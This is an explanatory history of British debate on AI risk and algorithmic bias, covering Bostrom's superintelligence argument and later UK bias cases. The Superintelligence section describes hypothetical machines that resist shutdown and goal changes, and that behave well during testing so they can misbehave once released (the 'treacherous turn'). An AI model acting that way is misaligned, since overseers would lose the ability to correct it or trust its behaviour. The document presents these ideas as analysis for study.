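Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought such coverage did harm. In *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he argued that people dismiss a claim within moments if it resembles other claims they find silly, or if taking it seriously would make them look foolish. This habit filters out a lot of nonsense, but it relies on past experience, which is a poor guide to a technology nobody has built. He doubted that researchers could escape the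 problem by talking only to important people, who have more reason than most to fear looking foolish. Price had hoped that Cambridge's name would help. He said that if the risks were real, it would be an additional danger for scholars to avoid them in order to stay respectable.

### Hawking, Musk and the open letter

The physicist Stephen Hawking had more public standing than any of CSER's founders. On 1 May 2014 The Independent published an article that Hawking co-wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Its headline began with Hawking's name. The article was prompted by *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine.

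Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, and they repeated Good's point that such machines might keep improving their own design. They distinguished this more distant danger from autonomous weapons and job losses. In the short term, they wrote, the effects of AI depend on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would surely do more than promise to leave the lights on, but that was roughly how the world was responding to AI.

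Only Russell worked on AI, though he had co-written its standard textbook. The article complained that hardly anyone studied the problem seriously outside four non-profit institutes, one of which was CSER. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on CSER's advisory board.

Elon Musk, another of CSER's advisers, was blunter. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, he told a questioner in the audience that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quotes the rest of his answer, in which he compared AI researchers to a man who summons a demon and is sure he can control it. Most press coverage was about the demon, but Musk had also said that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, at national and perhaps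 international level. This was a more specific request than most of the scientists made.

Hawking's best-known remark about AI came on 2 December 2014, in a BBC interview about his new speech software. The software learned how he wrote and suggested his next word, so the BBC asked him about AI in general. *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports his answer, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and said nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them, though he was betting that it would help.

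In January 2015 the same concern appeared in much milder language. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico with CSER's help and then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and called for research to ensure this, but it did not mention extinction. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind, and the total later passed 11,000.

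The letter is good evidence that leading researchers wanted work on safety, but not that they expected a disaster. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Margaret Boden, who thought human-level AI might never arrive. Four days later, Musk gave $10 million in grants for the research the letter called for, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

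Nick Bostrom, the founder of the Future of Humanity Institute, set out the fullest argument for these fears in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had stated the book's two central claims in an article two years earlier. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, found little difference between the two works' arguments for the first claim.

The argument starts from the premise that AI could come to exceed people at nearly everything. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, gives two reasons for this. There are several technical routes to superintelligence, so the failure of one would not rule it out, and intelligent machines could help to build better ones. Bostrom therefore thought superintelligence was a serious possibility within the century. The second reason is Good's intelligence explosion again, and Bostrom was no more certain than Good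 about how fast the machines would improve.

The next premise is that a highly capable machine will not necessarily have good aims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the *orthogonality thesis*: in principle, a machine could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine might use great skill of this kind to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. A common objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that making paperclips is pointless. Bostrom answered that even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would obey, a machine could be superb at planning without being rational in that fuller sense.

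The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom did not say that all of them are equally likely. The danger is real only if it is also hard to give a machine the aims its makers intend. A paper drafted by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) and published with the open letter gives the example of an engineer who tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, its best plan is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, for ever. The engineer wanted a clean floor but rewarded the collection of dirt, a mistake that somebody would notice in a vacuum cleaner and fix by rewriting the instruction.

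Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, that some intermediate steps are useful for almost any final goal, explains why a more capable machine might resist human control. A machine whose only aim is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it has more computers and electricity, fewer if someone changes its aim, and none if someone switches it off. It therefore has reason to gather resources, avoid being switched off and protect its goal from alteration, although nobody programmed it to do so and it has no fear of death. People come into conflict with it because they need the same land, energy and materials.

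Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as a machine that might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. The 2016 work on safe interruption adds the qualification that resistance to correction depends partly on how a machine learns.

The last premise is that a mistake might be irreversible. Engineers usually improve a product by watching it fail and fixing it, but Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it. He also argued that testing it beforehand might not help, because a clever enough machine with harmful aims would behave well to get itself released and misbehave only once people could no longer resist. He called this the *treacherous turn*.

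The theory that a harmful machine would hide its aims during testing makes evidence hard to gather. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine has harmful aims. If harmful and safe machines are both certain to pass the test, the chance is still 10 per cent after a pass. Critics can fairly object that no amount of good behaviour would then count against the theory. But this applies only to machines clever enough to recognise a test and behave well during it. Weaker ones would presumably reveal their aims, and engineers might be able to inspect a machine's workings instead of relying on its behaviour.

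Bostrom concluded from these premises that human extinction was a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligence, meaning an outcome without special precautions. The precautions he considered were limiting what the machine could do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world, and shaping its aims. He thought limits would be unreliable because a superintelligence would find ways around them that its makers had not imagined, so safety would depend on getting the aims right.

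The conclusion requires all four premises to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each premise has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance of catastrophe is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the result is 0.01 per cent. Readers who seem to disagree only moderately about each premise can therefore reach estimates of catastrophe that differ by a factor of hundreds.

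### Small probabilities and very large losses

Even the lower of these figures may justify some action, because the loss would be so large. An *expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. When CSER started, about 7 billion people were alive, so a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies has an expected loss of 700,000 lives. If a £10 million research programme could reduce that chance by a tenth, it would save 70,000 lives on average, at about £140 each. Very few medical treatments save lives so cheaply. The weak point in this calculation is the assumed reduction of a tenth, since nobody knows how much a given piece of research would reduce the risk.

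Russell and his co-authors made a version of this argument by comparing safety research to home insurance. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and a modest investment in safety research is likewise justified, they argued, as long as the chance of building human-level AI is not negligible. They added that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine". Tallinn compared the research to wearing a seat belt. However, insurers and car makers have records of how often houses burn and cars crash, and no such records exist for superintelligence.

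In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom also counted the people who would never be born if humanity died out. He argued that, on many theories of value, this gives even quite small reductions in existential risk enormous expected value. For example, if survival would lead to a million billion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of a million lives.

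However, the same calculation can justify almost anything. Sandberg mentioned the risk that somebody might destroy the world by summoning demons, which most people would spend nothing to investigate. But if the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is still 1,000 lives, and a government that followed this reasoning would fund research into demons ahead of many road-safety schemes. Philosophers call such reasoning *fanatical*, because even a very remote possibility can outweigh every ordinary concern if the imagined stakes are high enough.

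Sandberg admitted the difficulty in a comment under his post. One obvious rule would be to ignore any risk smaller than 1 in 7 billion a year, since it would cause less than one expected death a year among people now alive. Counting future generations removes that limit and leads towards "absurdly small probabilities". He also pointed out that nobody can measure such probabilities reliably. An argument that is 99.9 per cent certain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, so it would take three or four independent arguments of that quality to show that a risk is as low as 1 in 7 billion.

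This objection is a good reason to distrust conclusions that depend on minute probabilities and astronomical numbers of future people. It applies less to the people who gave the early warnings in Britain, because most of them did not think the probability was minute. At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected loss is 70 million people already alive, which is a large loss even without counting future generations. The dispute therefore depends on whether Bostrom's premises are plausible.

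### The sceptics' case

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex and one of Britain's best-known thinkers about AI, doubted the first premise. She advised CSER, which invited her to give a public lecture on 19 June 2015. Boden (2015) argued in *Human-level AI* that AGI was not close and might never be achieved, and that without it there would be no runaway superintelligence.

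Boden's main reason was the problem of relevance, or knowing which of countless facts matter in a given situation. *Professor Margaret Boden's talk*, a listener's account, gives one of her examples. A young man can pick 30 pounds of blackberries in a day and a young woman can pick 20. If asked how much they will pick together, a computer would answer 50, while an adult would smile and say it might be much less. Boden also thought that computer vision was still poor and that machines lacked a version of the web with its meaning labelled for them. Some in the audience objected that Google's and Facebook's systems could already recognise animal faces from any angle.

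Boden did not think there was anything magical about the brain, and in Oxford University Press's *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016) she said that AI could probably surpass human intelligence in principle. She doubted that it would in practice, and in 2015 there was plenty of evidence for her doubts. DeepMind's Atari agent, for instance, still played Frostbite badly after hundreds of hours of training. But she expected the obstacles to last for a very long time, and they did not. A University of Sussex profile quotes her as saying that it was "sheer fantasy" to think a machine could ever converse in a rich and subtle way with an educated person. Such conversations have become ordinary since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

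Boden's other reason, given in the British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, was that robots would not take over because they don't want anything and only do what people design them to do. This argument does not depend on what computers can do. It is a fair reply to films in which machines come to resent their makers, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose pi calculator has no desires either and causes harm by doing exactly what it was designed to do. Boden seems to have seen this, because she added that machines might solve the problems people give them in ways "which don't suit us".

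In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) accepted that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligence but thought this was no reason to delay research. He distinguished unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot, and put control in the first group. Engineers often work out how to make a technology safe while developing it. Early aircraft crashed frequently, for example, and designers learned from the wreckage. Whether the comparison holds depends on the premise about irreversible mistakes, because people can learn from a failure only if they survive it.

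Sceptics can also accept both of Bostrom's theses and still doubt that they describe the machines people will build. Bostrom reasoned about an agent that pursues one fixed goal with perfect consistency. People do not behave like that, and neither did any AI system in 2014 outside a narrow task. Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer products that obey their customers. Häggström (2018) examined this doubt in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, using human motives as his example. He also examined three other objections, including the possibility that a superintelligence would discover objective moral truths and act on them. He judged both theses open to criticism but found none of the objections conclusive.

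The sceptics' best case in 2015 was that the argument for catastrophic risk was speculative at every step, that existing systems gave it little support, and that there would be time to respond once later systems supported it. They turned out to be too confident about the last point, which was a forecast of how fast AI would progress.

### Linking near-term and long-term concerns

Boden ended by saying that the fear of superintelligence was mistaken but had done some good, because it had alerted AI researchers to problems that would arrive much sooner, such as unemployment, robot companions for lonely people, and autonomous weapons.

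Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had put both sets of problems in one document. Their short-term priorities included privacy, legal liability for driverless cars, and the possibility that income gaps caused by automation would fall along lines of race, class and gender. They cited the principles of robotics that the British research councils' group had drawn up in 2010. Their long-term priorities included problems such as how to verify a system that rewrites itself, and much of the technical work carried over from one list to the other. They distinguished *verification*, or checking that engineers built the system right, from *validity*, or whether they built the right system. Like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt, the admissions program at St George's, which they did not mention, was built right but was the wrong system, because it faithfully copied discriminatory decisions.

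The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which covered both, opened in Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Its subjects ranged from the transparency of algorithms to AI's effects on democracy. Price led it at first. Boden became an adviser to this centre too, according to Silicon Republic's *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*.

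In 2018 researchers from CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI over the following few years. The serious harms it described did not depend on superintelligence.

In a short 2019 article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of CSER argued that it was a mistake for researchers to divide into two camps, because the two sets of concerns were connected. The following year Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" were confusing, because they conflated how advanced a system is, how soon its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are and how extreme. For example, a fairly simple program in a nuclear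 warning system could cause a catastrophe tomorrow, and bias might still be a problem in a very advanced machine decades from now.

These writers were right that the two fields share methods and could share institutions, but the overlap is only partial. An audit can stop a recruitment program from marking down women, but it won't stop a superintelligence from resisting correction. Nor does research on the treacherous turn help women whose job applications have been rejected.

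### Routes into Westminster

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 produced little government action on catastrophic risk. Ritchie and colleagues follow the warnings from Hawking and Bostrom with a mention of the Alan Turing Institute, which leading universities set up in 2015 with government support. But the institute's stated mission was to make "great leaps" in the development and use of data science and AI, which does not suggest that ministers were worried about moving too fast.

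People who wanted the government to take the risk seriously had to find their own ways to reach it. CSER had thought about this from the beginning. Its first list of advisers, reproduced in the Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, included David Cleevely, founding director of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which brings academics together with government officials. CSER later held more than thirty workshops and briefings where researchers met people from government and industry, on subjects including computing, nuclear security and climate change. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes also sent joint written evidence to a Commons inquiry in 2016.

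Another route was all-party parliamentary groups, informal clubs of MPs and peers with a shared interest. Unlike select committees, they have no official powers and the government does not have to answer them, but they give outsiders a regular chance to meet politicians. CSER helped set up one for future generations, which argued that governments neglect risks that fall beyond the next election. An MP could join out of concern about climate change or pandemics without having any opinion about superintelligence. A separate group on AI had Boden as a scientific adviser, so the politicians most interested in the technology were hearing from one of the leading sceptics.

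By 2019 at least one person with policy experience had drafted detailed proposals for preventing risks from transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power. The author wrote *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks* as a personal project before going on to campaign for future generations, and did not publish it until 2022, so it cannot have had much direct influence. It is still a useful record of what someone concerned about these risks thought a British government could do.

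The draft borrowed its methods from the nuclear industry. It proposed an independent regulator staffed by technical experts, like the Office for Nuclear Regulation, and a system for sharing reports of unexpected AI behaviour, like the one nuclear operators use for accidents and near misses. It suggested that the government might vet staff at organisations such as DeepMind and make sure their computers were secure. It also asked for public money for safety research, estimating that £3 million, or 0.1 per cent of the research councils' annual budget, could pay for all the technical work then under way in the world.

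One of the draft's recommendations concerned the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies. In 2019 the register covered events with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the UK within five years. That threshold excluded very remote possibilities, however terrible, but the five-year limit would also have excluded a disaster certain to happen in year six. The draft asked the government to look at least 20 years ahead and to make a particular minister responsible for each risk.

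The author acknowledged that the main obstacle was disagreement among experts about how serious the danger was. Without agreement, it was not clear that a government would be sensible to recognise the danger officially. In the draft, the author therefore advised researchers to try to build a consensus first. In notes added in 2022, the author had become doubtful about several of the proposals, including the one for research funding, because government money for AI might make the systems more powerful instead of safer.

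## How can an algorithm discriminate, and which cases made this a UK policy problem?

The admissions program at St George's discriminated in the 1980s, and the arithmetic behind such cases is simple enough to follow without a theory about future machines. But bias only became a front-page political issue in Britain in August 2020. Within about two weeks, the Home Office gave up a tool for sorting visa applications, the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force over facial recognition, and the government abandoned an algorithm that had set A-level grades.

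### Why deleting the sensitive field does not remove the bias

In an invented example, a college gets 1,000 applications from each of two equally well-qualified groups, A and B. In the past, its staff admitted 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. The college trains a program on those decisions and deletes the field that records each applicant's group. It keeps the applicant's postcode, which indicates the right group 90 per cent of the time. Statisticians call such a field a *proxy*.

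| Postcode | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Admitted in the past | Rate the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of A | 900 | 100 | 360 + 20 = 380 | 38% |
| Typical of B | 100 | 900 | 40 + 180 = 220 | 22% |

Suppose the program admits new applicants at the rate it learned for their postcode. Nine-tenths of group A have an A postcode and one-tenth have a B postcode, and the reverse is true of group B, so the results are:

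- Group A: 0.9 × 38% + 0.1 × 22% = 36.4%
- Group B: 0.1 × 38% + 0.9 × 22% = 23.6%

The gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12.8, so most of it remains even though the program has no record of anyone's group. In general, if the proxy is right a fraction *p* of the time, the old gap is multiplied by (2*p* − 1)², so it disappears only when the postcode predicts group no better than chance. Deleting the postcode as well may not help much, because an applicant's school, hobbies and first name can together indicate their group.

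The program could even make matters worse. Suppose the college again has 600 places but gives them to the applicants with the highest scores. Everyone with an A postcode scores 38 and everyone with a B postcode scores 22, so all 600 places go to applicants with A postcodes. If the college picks among those applicants at random, it admits 54 per cent of group A and 6 per cent of group B.

The *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) calls the deletion of sensitive fields "fairness through unawareness" and warns that it often fails. The review was published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the government set up in 2018 to advise it on the ethics of data and AI. Deletion also rules out the kind of monitoring that the Commission for Racial Equality asked for in 1988, so the CDEI recommended keeping sensitive data for monitoring while leaving it out of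 individual decisions.

Bias can also arise without past prejudice. Facial recognition software may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups because its developers trained it on too few faces from those groups. The CDEI also described systems that showed job advertisements mostly to men because women cost more to advertise to and the designers had set the systems to get the most clicks per pound.

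An algorithm can discriminate without machine learning. The program in the illustration worked out the two rates from examples, but an administrator could have written the same rule by hand, as Franglen did at St George's. The harm to the people rejected is the same either way, but anyone who can read a handwritten formula can see which factors count, whereas bias in a large learned model may show up only when somebody tests it.

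People can also disagree about what an unbiased result would be. The CDEI gives the example of a bank that could aim to lend to men and women at the same rate, or to men and women with the same income at the same rate. Suppose the bank lends to every applicant who earns over £30,000, and 60 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women do. It then treats men and women with the same income alike, but lends to a larger share of the men. It could lend to equal shares only by setting a lower income limit for women than for men. No mathematical technique can settle which aim is fairer, though a court may have to decide whether the bank had a good enough reason for its rule.

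### Data protection and equality law

Two bodies of law apply to such decisions. Data protection law mainly governs how organisations use personal information, and it has long had special rules for decisions made without any human involvement. Under section 12 of the Data Protection Act 1998, people could write to an organisation to forbid it to make significant decisions about them by automatic means alone, for example about their creditworthiness or their performance at work, though probably few knew that they needed to write. If an organisation made such a decision without having received a notice, it generally had to tell the person, who then had 21 days to ask it to reconsider.

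The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from May 2018, put more responsibility on organisations. Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it had legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The Data Protection Act 2018 fitted the regulation into UK law. The regulation also required organisations to use personal data lawfully and fairly, and the CDEI notes that using data in breach of equality law is not lawful. Parliament relaxed the rule on automated decisions in 2025.

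The word "solely" limited Article 22. An organisation could avoid it by having a member of staff make the final decision, even if that person nearly always followed the computer. Police officers checked the facial recognition matches in South Wales, and caseworkers decided the visa applications, so the article would have been little use in either case.

The Equality Act 2010 applies whether or not a computer is involved. It protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, and distinguishes two main kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, which an organisation can hardly ever justify unless the characteristic is age. Indirect discrimination means applying the same "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone when that rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular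 disadvantage. This is lawful only if the organisation can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

If groups A and B were racial groups, the college's program would probably discriminate indirectly. It treats everyone with the same postcode alike, but it admits 23.6 per cent of one group and 36.4 per cent of the other. Nobody would have to prove that the college intended this. The college would have to justify using postcodes, and it would struggle, because the groups are equally qualified. An insurer might find postcodes easier to justify if it could show that burglary was more common in some of them. The CDEI added that using an accurate enough proxy might arguably count as direct discrimination.

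Under the *public sector equality duty*, in section 149 of the Act, public bodies must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The barrister Goudie (2020) explains in *PSED* that the duty concerns how a body makes a decision, not the result. It matters most for policies that look neutral, because officials are likely to miss their effects. Private companies have no equivalent duty.

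If many employers used the same recruitment program, it could shut people out of a whole industry without necessarily breaking equality law, by marking them down for something the Act does not cover, such as their accent or social class.

### The Home Office's visa tool

For several years the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications red, amber or green. The rating was supposed to determine only how closely a caseworker examined each application. Caseworkers spent more time on red applications and had to justify approving one to a more senior official. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), about 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones.

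The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in court. The government had admitted in a letter to Foxglove that nationality was one of the factors. The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities whose applications automatically got a red rating.

The tool used nationality itself rather than a proxy. The Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, so the Joint Council argued that the tool discriminated directly, as its barristers reported in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). But the Act lets ministers authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation. The dispute was therefore about whether the tool only directed scrutiny or in practice also decided who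 got a visa.

Foxglove argued that a red rating made caseworkers look for reasons to refuse, and cited the difference in success rates as evidence. The difference is weak evidence by itself, because a tool that accurately identified poor applications would also produce one. A better test would be to give caseworkers the same application with different ratings, much as Collier changed one candidate's race and sex at St George's. Foxglove had better evidence in a 2017 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, which called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool".

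The campaigners' other main argument was that the list created a feedback loop. A nationality could be listed for having many "adverse events", which included refused applications as well as visa overstays. Suppose 10 per cent of applications from each of two countries contain a serious fault, and an ordinary check finds half the faults while a close check finds them all. If only one country is on the list, officials will refuse 10 per cent of its applicants and 5 per cent of the other country's, and the difference will seem to justify the listing.

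The Home Office had not disclosed how the tool was designed, and there is no good evidence that it learned anything, although the UK Human Rights Blog likened it to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepMind's Atari agent. Officials can create the same feedback loop with a spreadsheet by updating a list of nationalities from their own refusal figures.

On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, and would not take nationality into account in the meantime. They denied that the tool was discriminatory. BBC News reported that the Home Office also rejected Foxglove's description of it as "speedy boarding for white people". Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. The campaigners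 got the tool withdrawn before a hearing, so no judge decided whether it was lawful and the case set no precedent.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

A week later, on 11 August, the Court of Appeal set a precedent in a case about live facial recognition. Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police had used a system called AFR Locate at about 50 public events. It compared faces from a live camera feed with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, which included suspects, vulnerable people and others "of possible interest". The system deleted the image if it found no match; otherwise it alerted an officer, who compared the two pictures and decided whether to intervene. The court's *Press Summary* (2020) says that the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people not on any watchlist.

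Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, on a shopping street in Cardiff in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He brought a case with support from the campaign group Liberty. The High Court rejected it on every point in September 2019, and he appealed on five grounds.

The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of Bridges's grounds of appeal. It found that the law and the force's own policies left officers too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on a watchlist, so the interference with his right to privacy was not "in accordance with the law". It also found that the force's assessment of the risks to personal data was deficient, because the force had assumed that the system did not infringe that right, and that the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

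The equality ruling was the most important for algorithmic bias. Bridges argued that the software might wrongly match women and people from ethnic minorities more often. If it wrongly flagged one white face in 2,000 and one black face in 1,000, for example, innocent black passers-by would be twice as likely to be scrutinised by an officer. The High Court had excused the force because nobody had suggested in April 2017, when the trial began, that the software might be biased. The Court of Appeal held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was. According to the Law Gazette, the court found that the breach covered both dates and was continuing.

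The judges added that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. Bridges therefore won this point without proving discrimination, which would have been nearly impossible without access to the software. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, saw the central question as whether the government or the affected person should have to test an algorithm. The Court of Appeal's full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, includes the principle that a public body without the relevant information has a duty to acquire it.

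The ruling did not ban facial recognition. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the system was disproportionate, because its potential benefits were great and its effect on him was minor. Under the equality duty, a police force that tested its software and carefully considered the results could decide how much weight to give them. If it then used software it knew to be biased, the remaining legal obstacle would be the ban on discrimination, which someone would have to enforce in a separate case.

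### The A-level algorithm

The 2020 exam grades affected far more people. On 18 March, the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19. To award grades without them, Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have got and to rank the students in each subject.

The teachers' estimates would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to about 65 per cent. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools had estimated more generously than others, so accepting the estimates would have penalised students whose teachers were strict. Ministers had instructed Ofqual to keep overall results close to those of earlier years as far as possible.

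In Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the regulator set out its method in full. For each school, subject and grade, it predicted the percentage of students who would get that grade or better:

prediction = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the percentage of the school's students who got that grade or better in the previous three years. The values *q* and *p* are the percentages that national patterns would predict from GCSE results, *q* for this year's students and *p* for the earlier ones, so *q* − *p* shows whether the new group is stronger. The factor *r* reduces this adjustment if GCSE results are missing for some students.

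In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7 per cent of a school's past students got an A*, *q* is 6.5 per cent, *p* is 5.2 per cent and *r* is 0.89. The formula predicts that 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9 per cent, of this year's students will get an A*. With 35 students, that rounds to three A* grades, which go to the three students whom the teachers ranked highest. The lowest-ranked student gets a U (ungraded), because the formula predicts that about 3 per cent will fall below an E. Exam boards then moved the grade boundaries slightly to fit national predictions.

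For large groups, this calculation did not use teachers' estimated grades, and a student's own GCSE results affected only the prediction for the group. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years and the new students had similar GCSE results to earlier students, the formula predicted no A* grades, however good the best student was. The formula used statistics from past results, but Ofqual's staff chose and wrote down each step. It was not machine learning in the sense that AlexNet was, although much of the public argument was about "the algorithm".

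Ofqual reported that the process lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000 of 718,276, and raised only 2.2 per cent. It lowered 35.6 per cent of grades by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. The regulator emphasised that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate, but a one-grade difference was enough for a student to lose a university place.

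Schools did not all fare alike. The table shows the percentage of A-level grades at A or above.

| Type of school or college | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form, further education or tertiary college | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

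The most likely explanation is a rule about small groups. No statistical method can reliably predict the results of a handful of students, so where a school had fewer than about 15 in a subject, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' estimates, and for the smallest groups it used them alone. Those estimates were generous, and independent schools tend to have small classes. The same pattern appears across subjects. In Latin, where 72 per cent of schools had the smallest groups, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than predicted, compared with half a point in psychology, where 8 per cent did. Part of the independent schools' gain may have been ordinary variation, because their results had fallen by 1.9 points the year before.

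Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any demographic or socio-economic group. This does not contradict the complaints, because a formula can be right on average for a group and badly wrong about individuals in it. School type is not a protected characteristic, so the advantage to independent schools did not by itself break equality law. Ofqual had tested the formula on 2019 results and found it about as accurate as ordinary marking, but the test assumed that schools ranked their students correctly.

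Ofqual published its method on 13 August, and the public reaction was furious. The decision to award the teachers' grades came four days later, on 17 August, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The reversal brought back the grade inflation that the formula was meant to prevent.

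### The CDEI's review of bias

The government already had a review of algorithmic bias under way, which the Chancellor had announced in the October 2018 Budget. The CDEI wrote that only a fairly small number of people were concerned about the subject at that time. By the time it published the final report on 27 November 2020, the exam results had made bias a mainstream issue, though the CDEI had finished most of its research before that summer. Its chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired Ofqual, and he stepped back from changes to the final version after the row over grades.

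The review covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, and concentrated on significant decisions about individuals. The CDEI commissioned a survey of existing research, invited evidence from the public, interviewed companies and polled public attitudes. It also paid the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, to study policing, and the company Faculty to compare technical methods of reducing bias. The review left out other forms of unfairness, such as arbitrary decisions, although arbitrariness was one of the main complaints about the A-level grades.

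The CDEI found clear evidence that algorithms could entrench old biases or create new ones, but much less evidence on whether they were more biased than the people they replaced. It saw a real chance to make recruitment fairer, because human recruiters are known to be biased and an organisation can test a program more reliably than a person. Recruiters' use of such tools was growing fast, but UK police forces had very few.

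Many organisations knew about the risk but didn't know how to address it. Several wrongly believed that data protection law stopped them from collecting data on race or religion to check for bias, when the 2018 Act specifically allows this for monitoring equality. Correcting a bias also carries legal risks. If the college in the illustration reserved places for group B, this could be positive discrimination, which is generally unlawful in Britain.

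The most demanding of the review's 17 recommendations was that the government should require every public body to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about people. Each body would have to explain why it had chosen the algorithm, what type it was, how staff used it and what the body had done to ensure fair treatment. This rule would have exposed much of what the Home Office kept secret about its visa tool. The CDEI also asked the government for guidance on how the Equality Act applies to algorithms, and for minimum ethical standards in public contracts for AI. It wanted the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, to make sure it had the staff and skills to investigate algorithms.

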